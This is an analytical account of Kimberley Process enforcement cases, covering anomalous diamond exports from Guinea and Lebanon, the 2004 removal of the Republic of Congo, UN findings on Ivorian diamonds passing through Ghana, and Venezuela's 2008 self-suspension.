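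Guinea's diamond exports rose more than sixfold by weight between 2006 and 2008, while the average price per carat fell by about three-quarters. The country exported 2.6 million more carats but earned only $23.8 million more, or about $9 for each extra carat. Either it had started exporting very different diamonds or someone was misstating their value.

The limit on exports would not have caught this. The newsletter *Other Facets number 31* reports that Guinea's production had also risen by 600% over three years, without explanation, so its recorded production was large enough to account for its exports. The jump and the falling price revealed the problem.

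A Kimberley Process team looked into the exports in 2009. It found that large shipments had begun in April 2007 and that the stones did not look like Guinea's usual production, according to *A Damning Trail of Smuggling, Money Laundering and Kosher KP Certs*, a column for the diamond trade site IDEX Online (Golan 2012). Most were declared as boart, a low-grade industrial diamond worth about $2 a carat. Guinea produced only 35,000 carats of boart in 2006, but its boart exports rose by about 633,000 carats in 2007 and nearly 2 million in 2008.

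The Guinean government offered little help. Officials had earlier denied any smuggling in the country, and even less information came out after the military coup of December 2008. Partnership Africa Canada suspected that diamonds were coming from rebel-held fields in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire. Golan wrote that the "consensus among those involved" was that most came from Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe, but didn't say who those people were or how they knew. Both the quantity and the type of the stones were wrong for Guinea, which is fairly strong evidence that many were foreign, but the evidence for any particular source is much weaker.

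Lebanon's diamond imports surged at the same time, from 186,365 carats in 2006 to about 1.7 million in 2007 and 2.4 million in 2008. Golan believed that these were the Guinean stones, exported with genuine certificates that Guinea should never have issued. The dates and quantities fit, though national totals can't prove the route. If he was right, Guinea's exports and Lebanon's imports would have matched, and a mirror comparison would have found nothing wrong.

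Lebanon had attracted suspicion before. In July 2005, while it was trying to rejoin the scheme after losing its membership in 2004, Global Witness (2005) found Lebanese customs records of $156 million in rough diamonds from the Republic of Congo. Such trade was legal between two non-members, but it weakened Lebanon's case for readmission. Once again, the evidence came from customs records instead of the scheme's own statistics.

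Partnership Africa Canada found that more than 97% of the diamonds Lebanon imported left soon after they arrived, although Lebanon had said it wanted to supply a new polishing industry. About 85% came in as industrial stones worth a couple of dollars a carat. Yet about 250,000 more carats left as gem-quality diamonds than had arrived as such, at 36 times their import value. Sorting can turn up a few good stones in a cheap parcel, but it is unlikely to turn up that many. More likely, someone described the stones falsely on import, export or both.

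Golan calculated that Lebanon's average export price in 2008 equalled its average import price, but so much relabelling should have raised the export price. Traders may have exported some other stones at reduced prices, or the two calculations may have used different versions of the data. Golan also calculated that exports in 2009 were worth 41% less per carat than imports, which makes no sense as ordinary business. He suspected that traders were using diamonds to move money.

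The Kimberley Process noticed both anomalies but did little about them. Partnership Africa Canada wrote in 2009, about six months after the first reports on Lebanon, that the scheme was still asking the Lebanese government "polite questions" and getting few answers. In June 2010, Smillie described both cases as still unresolved. In March 2012, Golan reported that the scheme had postponed a planned mission to Lebanon, mostly for political reasons.

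Guinea kept its membership, and its diamond boom did not last. It reported mining about 229,000 carats in 2019 and 129,000 in 2020, far less than before the jump. Mines may have run out or diggers moved on to other work, but one would also expect the fall if most of the diamonds had been mined in other countries. Several years before Guinea's exports rose sharply, the Republic of Congo lost its membership over exports it could not explain.

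## Republic of Congo, 2004: a statistical warning that led to removal

The Republic of Congo, whose capital is Brazzaville, lies across the Congo River from the much larger Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), one of the world's main diamond producers. The Republic of Congo mines very few diamonds, but traders had exported large quantities in its name for years before the Kimberley Process began. In 2002, Smillie described Brazzaville as a long-standing transit market for stones smuggled out of the DRC. Belgium recorded $2.2 billion of rough diamonds from the Republic of Congo between 1994 and 1999, or about 5% of world supply, followed by $116 million in 2000 and $223.8 million in 2001.

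The Kimberley Process admitted the Republic of Congo in 2003 anyway. According to Global Witness' *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth* (2004), governments qualified by passing the right regulations, and nobody assessed whether officials enforced them. The Republic of Congo had passed them, so it could issue genuine certificates for diamonds whose origin it couldn't explain.

### Exports without mines

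The Republic of Congo issued Kimberley Process certificates for about 5.2 million carats of diamonds. The campaign newsletter *Other Facets* (2004) put the country's production capacity at 55,000 carats a year, and Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) put its production at about 50,000.

The Republic of Congo had reported no production or imports at all, so its exports failed even the simplest check against supply.

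The scheme's statistics were still very poor. According to a progress report that Rock (2004) sent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 24 November 2004 from the Permanent Representative of Canada*, nearly half the members had submitted no figures a year earlier. A modest discrepancy would probably have gone unnoticed, but the Republic of Congo's was almost a hundredfold. Other Facets (2005) reports that anomalies in the trade and production data were central to the later decision to suspend the country.

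The prices were also oddly low. Exporters declared gem-quality stones in Switzerland at an average of 98 cents a carat, when the average market price for rough diamonds was $75.90. The Republic of Congo declared total exports of $53.8 million from April 2003 to May 2004, or about $10 a carat if the 5.2 million carats cover roughly the same period. The DRC's exports averaged about $24 a carat in 2003, which is a fairer comparison than the market price because the stones probably came from there. A poorer mix of stones might explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a price of 98 cents for gem-quality stones.

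Swiss officials told the Associated Press that they knew the stones were undervalued and had raised this with Kimberley Process officials, but that they couldn't refuse a parcel with a correct certificate. Most shipments went through Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates, and investigators believed the traders were avoiding the stricter checks in Antwerp.

### How the reviewers got in

The scheme could send a review mission only if the host government agreed. Canada chaired the Kimberley Process in 2004, and Smillie recounts that the Canadian chair travelled to Brazzaville and persuaded President Denis Sassou-Nguesso that his country needed a review to validate its continued membership. The president could have refused, but other governments already had the export figures, and a refusal would have left him with no answer to them. He may also have expected a short visit to find little.

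The Christian Science Monitor's *Diamond trade cleans up* pointed out that Canada, as chair, had chosen to send the mission and act on its findings, and that later chairs might be less aggressive.

The team worked in the country from 31 May to 4 June. Abbey Chikane, a former chair of the Kimberley Process who headed the South African Diamond Board, led the team. It included experts from Canada, Israel, the World Diamond Council and Partnership Africa Canada, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Republic of Congo Dropped from ‘Clean’ Diamond List*.

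The government told the team that all the diamonds it exported came from its own soil, mainly from the Likouala region in the north. The team interviewed officials and people in the trade, then chartered an aircraft and spent several hours looking for the mines. They found no mining in Likouala. The government had signed a contract with an Israeli firm to mine kimberlite, the rock in which diamonds reach the surface, but work hadn't started.

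A few hours of flying can't rule out all mining, since small pits are easy to miss under trees, but producing 5.2 million carats a year would have required digging on a large scale. The DRC had an estimated 700,000 small-scale diamond miners, according to the June 2004 issue of Other Facets, and it exported about 27 million carats in 2003, some of them from industrial mines. At that rate, the Republic of Congo would have needed roughly 135,000 diggers. Richer ground or an industrial mine would have required fewer people, but an industrial mine would have been easy to see from the air.

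The government also weakened its own case. Days after the visit, Robinson (2004) reported for the diamond trade site IDEX Online that the mining minister, Philippe Mvouo, had told journalists that "diamonds are being smuggled in" and that the authorities couldn't control the borders. Mvouo still maintained the government's "total innocence". Weak border control might excuse the smuggling, but it doesn't explain why officials certified the smuggled stones as local.

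An Associated Press reporter obtained the team's confidential report. Balint-Kurti, in *Smuggled African diamonds entering market through UAE and Switzerland, investigators say*, quotes its conclusion that declared exports were about 100 times estimated production. The investigators wrote that almost all the exported diamonds had entered the country "without any official documentation whatsoever".

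The investigators added that nobody could guarantee that these diamonds were free of conflict, which is a weaker claim than saying that rebels had sold them. Louis-Marie Djama, an official at the mining ministry, objected that there were no conflict diamonds that could have come into the country. He had a point about the evidence, since the published findings don't trace any stones to a rebel group. But the team didn't need to trace them, because members undertake to run controls designed to keep conflict diamonds out, and a government that can't say where nearly all its exports come from has no such controls.

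### Removal by chair's notice

On 9 July 2004, five weeks after the team left, the chair, Tim Martin, issued a notice with a new list of members that left out the Republic of Congo. Martin said the authorities had been unable to account for the "massive discrepancy" in their exports (Balint-Kurti, 2004, *Congo Suspended From World*). The Plenary did not vote on the decision. Its members weren't due to meet until the end of October, when a single objection could have blocked it.

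The chair relied on a loose rule. Membership was open to governments "willing and able" to meet the scheme's requirements, so the chair could treat removal as a correction to the list of those that did. Officials had coined the phrase "dropped from the list" in 2003 for countries that failed a check of their credentials, and Smillie calls it a euphemism. Lebanon was dropped in the same way in April 2004 because it hadn't passed the necessary law. Anyone can check whether a law exists, but in the Congolese case the chair was judging how a government ran its controls, which a government can dispute much more easily.

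It's doubtful whether the founding text gave the chair this power. In its 2006 review, the Kimberley Process recorded that its formal dispute procedure had been used once and had ended in a removal, presumably this one. That procedure lets the chair inform the other members of a concern and start a dialogue about it, but not expel anyone.

Members also had to put the removal into their own laws. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1459/2004* (2004), dated 16 August, replaced the European Union's list of members and took effect on publication the next day. The law that governed Antwerp therefore still listed the Republic of Congo as a member for 39 days after the chair's notice.

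The Congolese government called the country's removal "arbitrary" and demanded reinstatement, and Djama accused other members, above all the DRC, of conspiring against it. The government got little sympathy. The World Diamond Council welcomed the decision, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Endorses Kimberley Process Chair Decision on RoC* (2004). In the British parliament, a minister supported the decision and offered to consider requests for technical help (Hansard (2004)).

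The members wrote rules for such cases only afterwards. Until then, the Participation Committee, which advises the chair on membership, had a mandate only to assess applicants. The October Plenary extended the committee's mandate to existing members that broke the rules and required the chair to seek its advice. This gave later removals a firmer basis in the rules but made it harder for a chair to act alone.

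### Where the diamonds went

The DRC's official exports rose quickly once Brazzaville's certificates became useless, as would be expected if smugglers had been crossing the river to obtain them. Other Facets reported a 30% increase between 10 and 30 July. According to the progress report that Rock sent, exports rose by $20 million a month, to a total of $81 million in July.

The jump may not have lasted. The Kimberley Process puts the DRC's 2004 exports at $771 million. If July accounted for $81 million of that, the other eleven months averaged about $63 million, close to the level before the removal. In July, dealers may have sold a backlog that they could no longer send through Brazzaville.

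The DRC's exports for the year were still $129 million higher than in 2003, but the removal was only one possible cause. The DRC was also opening new trading offices in three diamond regions, and the value of its exports had already risen by 62.5% the year before. The timing of the July jump is good evidence that many of Brazzaville's diamonds had come from the DRC, but much weaker evidence that they stayed in legal channels afterwards.

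Some of the trade went elsewhere. On the day of the removal, Global Witness warned that the smuggled stones might move to "a new smugglers' paradise". A year later it found $156 million of diamonds from the Republic of Congo in the customs records of Lebanon, which was also outside the scheme. That is nearly three times the total exports the Republic of Congo had declared for the 14 months to May 2004. Part of it may have arrived before the removal, and Lebanese officials may have recorded more realistic prices, so the trade hadn't necessarily grown, but the Republic of Congo evidently still had a buyer for its diamonds.

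The Kimberley Process feared this could happen on a larger scale. Its 2006 review advised members to exclude countries only in the most serious cases and, if possible, to avoid pushing so much trade outside the scheme that a "parallel trading circuit" developed. Lebanon rejoined in September 2005 and could then no longer lawfully import diamonds from the Republic of Congo.

### The terms of return

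In September 2004, the Participation Committee set out what the Republic of Congo would have to do to rejoin. One condition was a survey of the country's diamond potential by independent geologists. The government accepted the terms and said it would submit its evidence as soon as possible, but members did not readmit the country until November 2007, after it had hosted another review. By then it had convinced experts that it had tightened its controls, according to Diamond World's *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP*.

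Asking for the survey was sensible because it gives other members an estimate of what the country could plausibly mine, which the government can't change by reporting different figures. If exports later rise far above that estimate, members can see that something is wrong without visiting the mines. The survey can't show who dug up a particular stone, however, so a smuggler can still pass off foreign diamonds as local as long as total exports remain plausible.

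Such estimates are also rough. Experts whom the Kimberley Process sent to Liberia in 2005 could only put the country's potential production at 100,000 to 400,000 carats a year. An estimate that vague can expose a government that exports a hundred times what it mines, but not one that exports twice what it mines.

### Why it worked

The size of the discrepancy made this case unusually easy to prove. The government explained its exports by saying the mines were in the north, and the flight over Likouala let the reviewers check this without relying on anything the government gave them. If they had spent the week in ministries in Brazzaville, they would have had only implausible figures and an official assurance.

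Canada was also unusually well placed to act. Martin chaired both the scheme and the Participation Committee, which advised on membership, and another Canadian, Rob Dunn, chaired the Working Group on Statistics, which oversaw the figures. Canada also issued the notice. Holding all these roles probably helped it move quickly, but if the evidence had been weaker, other members might reasonably have objected to one country having so large a role in the process.

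Removing the Republic of Congo did the other members very little harm. Its declared exports came to roughly 0.2% of the nearly $25 billion in trade that members reported for 2003, so no trading centre depended on them, and the DRC stood to gain from their disappearance. The members' small stake probably mattered more than the Kimberley Process acknowledged in 2006, when it credited the result to its ability to deal with problems in a "transparent and decisive" way. The decision was decisive, but the mission's report was confidential, and the public learned much of its contents from a leak. The findings on Zimbabwe a few years later were also clear, but the members couldn't agree to exclude that country, which was a much more important producer.

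The same 2006 review described the removal as proof that the scheme had "teeth". Members discussed turning the precedent into a full suspension procedure, with removal and readmission criteria that would apply to all members, but did not reach consensus.

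## Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire: a review that missed what UN investigators found

In September 2002 a rebellion split Côte d'Ivoire, in West Africa, and left a movement called the Forces nouvelles in control of the north, including the country's two main diamond areas, around Séguéla and Tortiya. The government banned diamond exports that November. Côte d'Ivoire joined the Kimberley Process in 2003 but certified no diamonds. The case fitted the scheme's narrow definition of conflict diamonds exactly, so members had no reason to argue about whether the scheme covered it.

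They also knew that the mining continued. The European Union monitored the fields by satellite at the Kimberley Process's request, and from January 2004 the images showed organised digging at Bobi, near Séguéla. In November 2005 Global Witness warned that diamonds from rebel areas were leaving through neighbouring countries, and the Plenary in Moscow urged members to keep them out of the legal trade. That December the UN Security Council (2006) banned all countries from importing rough diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire.

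Nobody had yet established how the stones reached buyers. Ghana, on the eastern border, was an obvious route. It had been a Participant in good standing since 2003, mined its own diamonds and could issue certificates. The most important dealers in Ivorian stones had moved there when the war began.

### Two inquiries into one trade

A Kimberley Process team visited Ghana in December 2005 (Partnership Africa Canada, *Killing Kimberley?*, 2006). A few months later, five experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General began investigating breaches of the sanctions on Côte d'Ivoire (UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire, *Report of the Group of Experts*, 2006).

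| | Kimberley Process review | UN Group of Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Check Ghana's controls against the scheme's rules | Investigate Ivorian diamond exports, as well as arms flows and sanctions on three individuals |
| Time | One visit; reviews then usually took about three days | Six months, from March 2006 |
| Places | Ghana, with a review of Togo in the same month | 24 countries, including Ghana, Mali, Belgium, Israel and the United Arab Emirates |
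| Access | By agreement with Ghana's government | Rebel permission to enter the mines; help from UN peacekeepers and Belgian police |
| Method | Review of the government's system, without company audits | Authenticated documents, or at least two independent sources for each finding |
| Report | Still a draft after eight months | Finished in August 2006 and published in October |

Smillie later wrote that the Kimberley Process team had missed the Ivorian trade entirely and that its report took a year. The first claim may be a little unfair, because the Kimberley Process (2006) told the UN General Assembly in November 2006 that its own review, as well as the UN inquiry, had "indicated the possibility" of Ivorian stones passing through Ghana. But the UN findings were already out by then, and the review had still been a draft that summer, so the warning may have been added late. Even if the team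 suspected something in December 2005, the members put no pressure on Ghana until the UN experts reported.

### What the UN experts found

The experts first examined the supply of diamonds. In April 2006 they and a Kimberley Process team flew over the diamond fields by helicopter, then inspected the sites around Séguéla on foot. At Bobi they found a large open pit that people had dug with shovels, picks and small water pumps. Rebel soldiers controlled the mining, and at least 50 of them lived in a camp nearby. The rebels' political leader, Guillaume Soro, said his movement did not benefit directly from diamonds, which is hard to reconcile with what the team saw.

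The Kimberley Process experts then estimated how much the fields could produce. For ground along the rivers, they multiplied the area by an assumed yield, which works out at 0.03 to 0.09 carats per square metre. At that rate, the 640,158 square metres of one group of river deposits would yield between 19,205 and 57,614 carats. For the rock at Bobi, they used the length, width and depth of the pit and assumed that miners recovered fewer of the diamonds as they dug deeper.

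The total came to between 114,515 and 213,545 carats a year, worth between $9.2 million and $23.5 million at pre-war prices of $80 to $110 a carat. An earlier Kimberley Process estimate of 200,000 carats falls within this range. The highest carat estimate is nearly twice the lowest, mainly because nobody had measured how many diamonds the river gravel contained. Partnership Africa Canada cited the UN experts as finding that up to $23 million in conflict diamonds entered the legal trade each year. That figure is the top estimate for everything the fields produced, whether the stones left through Ghana, left through Mali or stayed in the country.

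In Ghana, a state-owned firm, the Precious Minerals Marketing Company, ran the export trade. Licensed agents bought stones in the mining areas and brought them to licensed foreign buyers, who had to trade inside the company's building in Accra and pay through the central bank. The company's valuers inspected each parcel before export. The arrangement looked strict, but the UN experts found that it worked badly:

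- The company had registered only 19 agents, yet an average of 70 people a year sold diamonds to the foreign buyers between 2003 and 2005.
- At the diamond market in Akwatia, the centre of Ghana's mining, sellers without valid licences offered the experts rough diamonds.
- The company's valuers had reported five suspicious shipments since 2003. The company investigated none of them and gave the stones back to their owners.
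- Ghana apparently derived its production figures from its exports, and its chief inspector of mines said it had no credible geological estimate of what the country could produce.

The last of these faults disabled the basic check of exports against supply. If officials calculate production from export figures, the two will match no matter how many foreign stones the exports include.

The export figures themselves had changed a good deal:

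| Year | Ghana's exports (carats) | Value ($ million) | Price per carat ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 626,840 | 10.6 | 16.95 |
| 2002 | 969,120 | 20.2 | 20.88 |
| 2003 | 916,688 | 21.8 | 23.76 |
| 2004 | 920,275 | 26.3 | 28.60 |
| 2005 | 1,013,616 | 33.9 | 33.42 |

The UN experts thought that stones from Côte d'Ivoire and from Liberia, which was under its own diamond embargo, best explained the growth. The increase in weight is weak evidence that Ivorian stones contributed, because most of it came by 2002 and the war in Côte d'Ivoire began only that September. Between 2002 and 2005 the weight rose by 5%, but the price rose by 60%. That could reflect Ivorian stones, which were similar in size to Ghana's but of better quality.

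A rough calculation suggests that smuggling from Côte d'Ivoire was probably not the whole explanation. If Ghana's own diamonds kept their 2002 price and Ivorian ones were worth $80 to $110 a carat, Ghana's exports would have had to include between 143,000 and 215,000 Ivorian carats to reach the average price of 2005. That is at least two-thirds of the highest estimate of Ivorian production, and smugglers were also taking Ivorian diamonds through Mali. Ghanaian officials said exports had grown because an open market now got sellers better prices and because Ghanaian stones were no longer being smuggled into Côte d'Ivoire. Both explanations may be partly true, but the marketing company admitted that it couldn't prove its supply was clean.

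The evidence about traders was more specific. Two Belgian brokers who had specialised in Ivorian diamonds moved their buying offices to Ghana in 2003 and became its biggest diamond exporters. Belgian police told the UN experts that at least one of them still had regular phone contact with Ivorian numbers. The files of the Antwerp companies the brokers bought for contained identity documents linked to the main dealers in Séguéla. One of the brokers said he had seen Ivorian dealers around the marketing company's building but denied buying from them.

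In July 2006, after a visit from the UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire, officials in Dubai stopped a parcel of diamonds that carried a genuine Ghanaian certificate and concluded that the stones weren't Ghanaian. The experts later learned informally that Dubai had released the parcel to the importer, apparently without a proper investigation.

The prices, the missing licences, the brokers' contacts and the Dubai parcel came from different sources and support the same conclusion, so the overall finding is fairly strong, although none of the evidence traces a particular stone from a rebel pit to a Ghanaian certificate. It is much less clear how many stones were involved.

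### Why the review fell short

Review reports are confidential, so any explanation has to rest on how reviews generally worked and on how the UN experts got their evidence.

Lack of time explains only part of this case, though the Kimberley Process itself gave it as the general reason its reviews missed problems. The UN experts learned about the unregistered sellers, the five returned shipments and the circular production figures from officials in Accra and a couple of trips to Akwatia. A team with three days could have asked for the same lists. Time mattered more for the work on traders, which took the experts to Mali, Belgium, Israel and Dubai.

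A good review should have caught the unlicensed sellers and unreliable production figures. Reviews examined systems, not shipments, so the team wasn't expected to open parcels, but these were faults in the system. The team may have missed them because reviews checked more carefully whether rules existed than whether anyone followed them. Global Witness' *The Kimberley Process at Risk* (2006) criticized the lack of any systematic evaluation of how governments monitored their diamond companies.

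The lack of power to investigate traders is a better explanation, although the UN experts couldn't force anyone to cooperate either. One dealer in Séguéla refused to arrange an inspection of his stock in Abidjan, and some interviews took place in a rebel commander's house with the commander present. But the experts had a mandate to follow the diamonds wherever they went, so they could question dealers in one country and then ask the police in another what they knew. The Kimberley Process team was there to review Ghana, and most of the evidence about the brokers was in Antwerp.

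Reliance on the host's records probably mattered just as much. The UN experts also used records from Ghanaian officials, including the export table and the list of agents. They then compared these records with one another and with evidence from outside the country.

The mandate and the missing second source therefore explain more of what the review missed than the length of the visit does. Neither explains why the report was late. Under the scheme's 60-day timetable for drafting and comments, members should have had it by the spring of 2006.

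### Three months to fix the controls

By mid-October 2006 the World Diamond Council had responded to the UN report by urging dealers to treat Ghana's certificates with the "greatest caution", according to IDEX Online's *WDC* (2006). Ghanaian officials strongly denied that Ivorian stones had entered their supply. Botswana, which chaired the Kimberley Process that year, sent a special envoy to Ghana, and the envoy found the UN experts' conclusions credible.

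The Plenary met in Gaborone from 6 to 9 November and concluded that there "may be credible indications" that Ghana had broken the rules. It agreed an action plan with the Ghanaian government, which had three months to tighten its controls, with a review mission to follow by 28 February 2007. In the meantime, according to Partnership Africa Canada, outside experts had to oversee all diamond exports from the country. The World Diamond Council agreed to inspect the stones. If Ghana failed, it could lose its place in the scheme.

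This was milder than the removal of the Republic of Congo in 2004, but nearly all of that country's exports were unexplained, whereas most of Ghana's probably did come from Ghana. Outside inspection kept legal miners in business while the members dealt with the suspect exports. It also gave the members a measure between doing nothing and expelling a country, which they had lacked before.

Ghana still needed production figures that didn't depend on its exports. The Gaborone Plenary heard about a thorough assessment of the Republic of Congo's diamond capacity by France's geological survey, but Ghana had nothing comparable. A US embassy cable from December 2006, published by Scoop, described Ghanaian agencies developing a way to collect independent figures and compare them with exports. All the records were still handwritten. In January, GhanaWeb (2007) reported that Abbey Chikane, who had led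 the mission to Brazzaville, had visited Ghana with another team and said the country had yet to quantify its mine production.

In Côte d'Ivoire, UN peacekeepers had begun taking monthly aerial photographs of the two main diamond areas from fixed reference points. A flight over Séguéla in November 2006 revealed a new pit. Even without the miners' cooperation, such photographs can show whether mining is growing, but not where the diamonds go.

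The promised review mission had not left by its deadline. On 27 March 2007 the European Commission (2007) announced a Canadian-led team with members from the Commission, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the World Diamond Council and Global Witness. Experts analysed photographs of Ghana's diamonds. Modern Ghana reported that officials who asked not to be named said the review had found no evidence of systemic violations.

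That result doesn't show that the UN experts were wrong. The mission came after months of outside inspection, when smugglers would have had good reason to use another route. The photographic method was also weak. The Kimberley Process had admitted in November 2006 that the industry had no digital pictures of typical Ivorian production for comparison. Its other tool, a profile of stone sizes from a given field, worked only on unsorted diamonds, and exporters invariably sorted the Ivorian ones.

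The November 2007 Plenary in Brussels praised Ghana for monitoring exports, licensing miners and producing accurate production data. According to the Kimberley Process, members then agreed to a "risk-based approach" to monitoring Ghana's exports. Ghana kept its membership throughout.

Better controls in Ghana could not stop the Ivorian trade. In late 2006 the UN experts found that the diamonds were going especially to Mali. Mali was outside the Kimberley Process, so it issued no certificates for members to question, and they could not threaten to expel it. In June 2010 Smillie still listed conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire among the stones evading the scheme. The Security Council ended its diamond embargo in April 2014, in resolution 2153, after the war had ended and Côte d'Ivoire had made progress towards meeting the Kimberley Process's requirements.

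Ghana hosted another review visit from 9 to 12 March 2026, according to Angel Online (2026). The state-run Ghana Gold Board now represents the country on diamond controls, and its chief executive cited continued oversight around Akwatia. GhanaWeb (2026) reported that Ghanaian officials were to brief the visitors on the law, export procedures and internal controls.

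## Venezuela: a member that stopped reporting

In 2005 Venezuela stopped officially exporting diamonds and stopped answering the Kimberley Process's letters, although its miners kept digging. This left other members with no official parcels to inspect, whereas they could insist that experts look at each parcel from Ghana, which kept exporting while they questioned its controls.

Venezuela began as an ordinary member. In May 2003 three ministries issued regulations to bring the diamond trade into line with the scheme, and for about a year officials submitted the required statistics, according to Partnership Africa Canada's *Other Facets* (2008). They also filed an annual report in 2004. In January 2005 the government split its mining and energy ministry in two and made the new ministry responsible for diamonds. The last statistics covered the first quarter of 2005, and by the middle of the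 year Venezuela had stopped issuing certificates.

Jose Khan, the central bank director, later said that Venezuela had exported about 3,000 carats a month but stopped when it found that it couldn't verify the diamonds' legitimacy (Reuters' *Venezuela to rejoin global group fighting conflict diamonds* (2016)). A government that can't verify its diamonds should stop certifying them, but it should also tell the other members and try to stop people from exporting without certificates. Khan's figure also looks too high. Venezuela officially exported only 33,000 carats after joining the scheme, or about 1,200 a month up to March 2005. Partnership Africa Canada blamed high taxes, currency controls and official incompetence for driving dealers underground.

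### Why the statistics looked clean

Suppose a Venezuelan miner sells a diamond to a dealer, who takes it through Brazil to Guyana. An exporter there passes it off as Guyanese and obtains a genuine certificate, and Antwerp records an import from Guyana. The Guyanese and Belgian figures match, and so do Venezuela's, because it reports no exports and no other member reports importing anything from it. A mirror comparison can detect the smuggling only if somebody records the stones as Venezuelan. Comparing Venezuela's exports with its supply wouldn't reveal it either, because exports of zero can't exceed supply.

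The best statistical clue was in Guyana's production figures. Golan (2006), in *PAC Calls for Venezuela’s Expulsion from KPCS*, reported that over about ten years Venezuela's declared production had fallen from 300,000 carats a year to fewer than 30,000, while Guyana's had risen from about 50,000 to almost 400,000. Partnership Africa Canada said that mining had changed little in either country, which suggests large-scale smuggling.

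Guyana's production, however, had risen by about 350,000 carats, and Partnership Africa Canada estimated Venezuela's entire output at 150,000. Even if every Venezuelan stone went to Guyana, that would explain less than half of the increase. Either Guyana was mining more than the campaigners thought, or their estimate for Venezuela was too low, or stones were also coming from somewhere else.

False papers were cheap in Guyana. Partnership Africa Canada's *Diamonds and Human Security* (2009) reported that blank, signed production sheets were said to cost $1 per carat on the streets of Georgetown, the capital. Guyana's diamond exports averaged about $162 a carat in 2008. When Partnership Africa Canada showed Guyana's mining regulator some suspicious export files, the regulator replied that it had sent a team to check one exporter's sudden boom, but the boom had ended before the team arrived.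 It had fined another exporter. Partnership Africa Canada acknowledged that Guyana was trying harder than most. A Kimberley Process team visited the country in 2007 but didn't go to the border areas where the group had reported smuggling.

### The 2006 field investigation

Partnership Africa Canada first heard of problems in Venezuela in 2005, through rumours in Antwerp. Its researchers followed the cross-border route in March and April 2006 for *Triple Jeopardy* (2006), and a team investigated Venezuela's own trade that October. The team worked in Caracas, in the towns and remote mining areas of Bolívar state, and across the border in Boa Vista, Brazil, according to the organization's *Other Facets* (2006).

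The researchers watched people mining around Icabarú and surveyed diamond dealers in Santa Elena de Uairén, a town near the Brazilian border. Miners and officers of their cooperatives admitted hiding most of their production from the government, and Venezuelan mine inspectors guessed that miners declared 10% or less. Dealers said they moved tens or even hundreds of thousands of carats a year through Boa Vista to Georgetown. The dealers may have exaggerated their business, but the miners had little to gain by confessing to an offence, and the inspectors were admitting that their own controls had failed.

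The estimate of 150,000 carats a year is harder to judge. Venezuela later reported 16,981 carats for 2006, according to the Guyanese newspaper Kaieteur News (2008). If that figure was for production, it is about 11% of the campaigners' estimate, close to what the inspectors had guessed. But Kaieteur News also credited Partnership Africa Canada with an estimate of almost 300,000 carats, nearly twice the one in the group's own newsletter.

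Counting jigs, the vibrating sieves that separate diamonds from gravel, gives another rough check. A reporter for the diamond trade magazine Rapaport visited Chiguao, a jungle settlement that planes supplied with fuel, and found about 500 miners and at least 100 jigs nearby (Rapaport's *Battleground in Venezuela*). Partnership Africa Canada reported that one size of jig in Guyana averaged 42 carats a week and that another jig typically produced about 18. At those rates, 100 jigs working all year would produce between 95,000 and 218,000 carats. Venezuelan ground may have been poorer, and jigs break down, but Chiguao was only one site, so 150,000 carats a year for the whole country is believable.

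Venezuela's government blamed these miners for silting up the reservoir behind the country's main hydroelectric dam, and in August 2006 it gave them four days to stop all mining in southern Bolívar. Miners in Icabarú told Rapaport that they never received the promised resettlement money. In September soldiers blew up mining equipment and shot five miners dead near La Paragua. Other miners moved deeper into the jungle. The state could evidently reach the diamond fields by helicopter but was unable or unwilling to regulate them.

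### Two years of letters

Partnership Africa Canada called for Venezuela's expulsion. The November 2006 Plenary instead decided to send a review mission urgently, but the mission still needed Venezuela's consent. Working groups wrote to the Venezuelan government, and several governments sent their ambassadors to make the case. Karel Kovanda, the European Commission official who chaired the scheme in 2007, tried and failed to meet Venezuela's delegation at the United Nations. The Commission told Partnership Africa Canada that it should never have published its report.

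An Angolan official, Alberto Fançony, had more success. In June 2007 he travelled to Venezuela and brought the vice minister of mines, Iván Hernández, to a Kimberley Process meeting in Brussels. Hernández said that Venezuela had produced no diamonds for more than a year, and that a mission to check this would infringe its sovereignty. His claim is hard to reconcile with the figure of 16,981 carats for 2006, unless miners produced all of them early that year.

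That November, Venezuela handed over statistics and annual reports and agreed to a visit in the first quarter of 2008. The members assembled a team that included campaigners, but the quarter ended without a date for the visit. They then settled on 6 May, and Venezuela stopped replying again.

Partnership Africa Canada complained of a double standard, since the members had been much tougher on Ghana. Some people argued that Venezuela mattered less because its smuggled diamonds probably didn't finance a war. Smillie, then the group's research coordinator, answered that Russian and Canadian diamonds probably didn't either, and those countries still had to meet the rules. He was right about the rules, though the members' lack of urgency is easier to understand if they believed the smuggling wasn't financing a war.

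They also had less leverage over Venezuela than over Ghana. Ghana accepted outside inspectors because it wanted to keep selling diamonds through official channels. Venezuela wasn't using those channels, so the threat of losing access to them meant little.

### Self-suspension, and then a visit

On 18 June 2008, Venezuela's ambassador to India told a Kimberley Process meeting in New Delhi that his country would suspend itself for at least two years. *Venezuela Suspends Itself from the Kimberley Process* (Golan, 2008) reports that diplomacy led by the European Commission had persuaded Venezuela to go before the members forced it out. No review team had yet visited the country.

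Rapaport's *Venezuela’s Defection* described a "collective sigh of relief" in the industry. By suspending itself, Venezuela spared the other members much bad publicity and a complicated expulsion that any one of them could have blocked. Campaigners also called the self-suspension satisfactory for now. But Alex Yearsley of Global Witness asked who would monitor the diamonds that people were still digging up, and how the members would now pressure the government.

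A review team visited Venezuela in October 2008, almost two years after the Plenary had called for an urgent mission. The Venezuelan government chose who could come, where they went and what they discussed. It barred civil society groups, which Partnership Africa Canada said had never happened on a review before. The team did not see the mining areas or the border towns where dealers bought the diamonds. In the Republic of Congo, by contrast, reviewers had chartered an aircraft to look for the mines.

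Accounts of what the team found differ. The 2009 review says the team reported "essentially what the Venezuelan government told it". Smillie, who edited that review, wrote a year later that the team had corroborated many of Partnership Africa Canada's findings. Both could be true if officials admitted that they had lost control of the trade, as their decision to suspend it implied. But the team didn't visit the diamond fields, so it couldn't test the government's claim that it was halting production.

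The Plenary met in New Delhi in November and called the visit successful. In its communiqué, Kimberley Process (2008), it set out the terms of the separation:

- Venezuela would neither export nor import rough diamonds for two years.
- It would keep all its other rights, including its place in meetings and working groups.
- It would go on reporting its diamond production.
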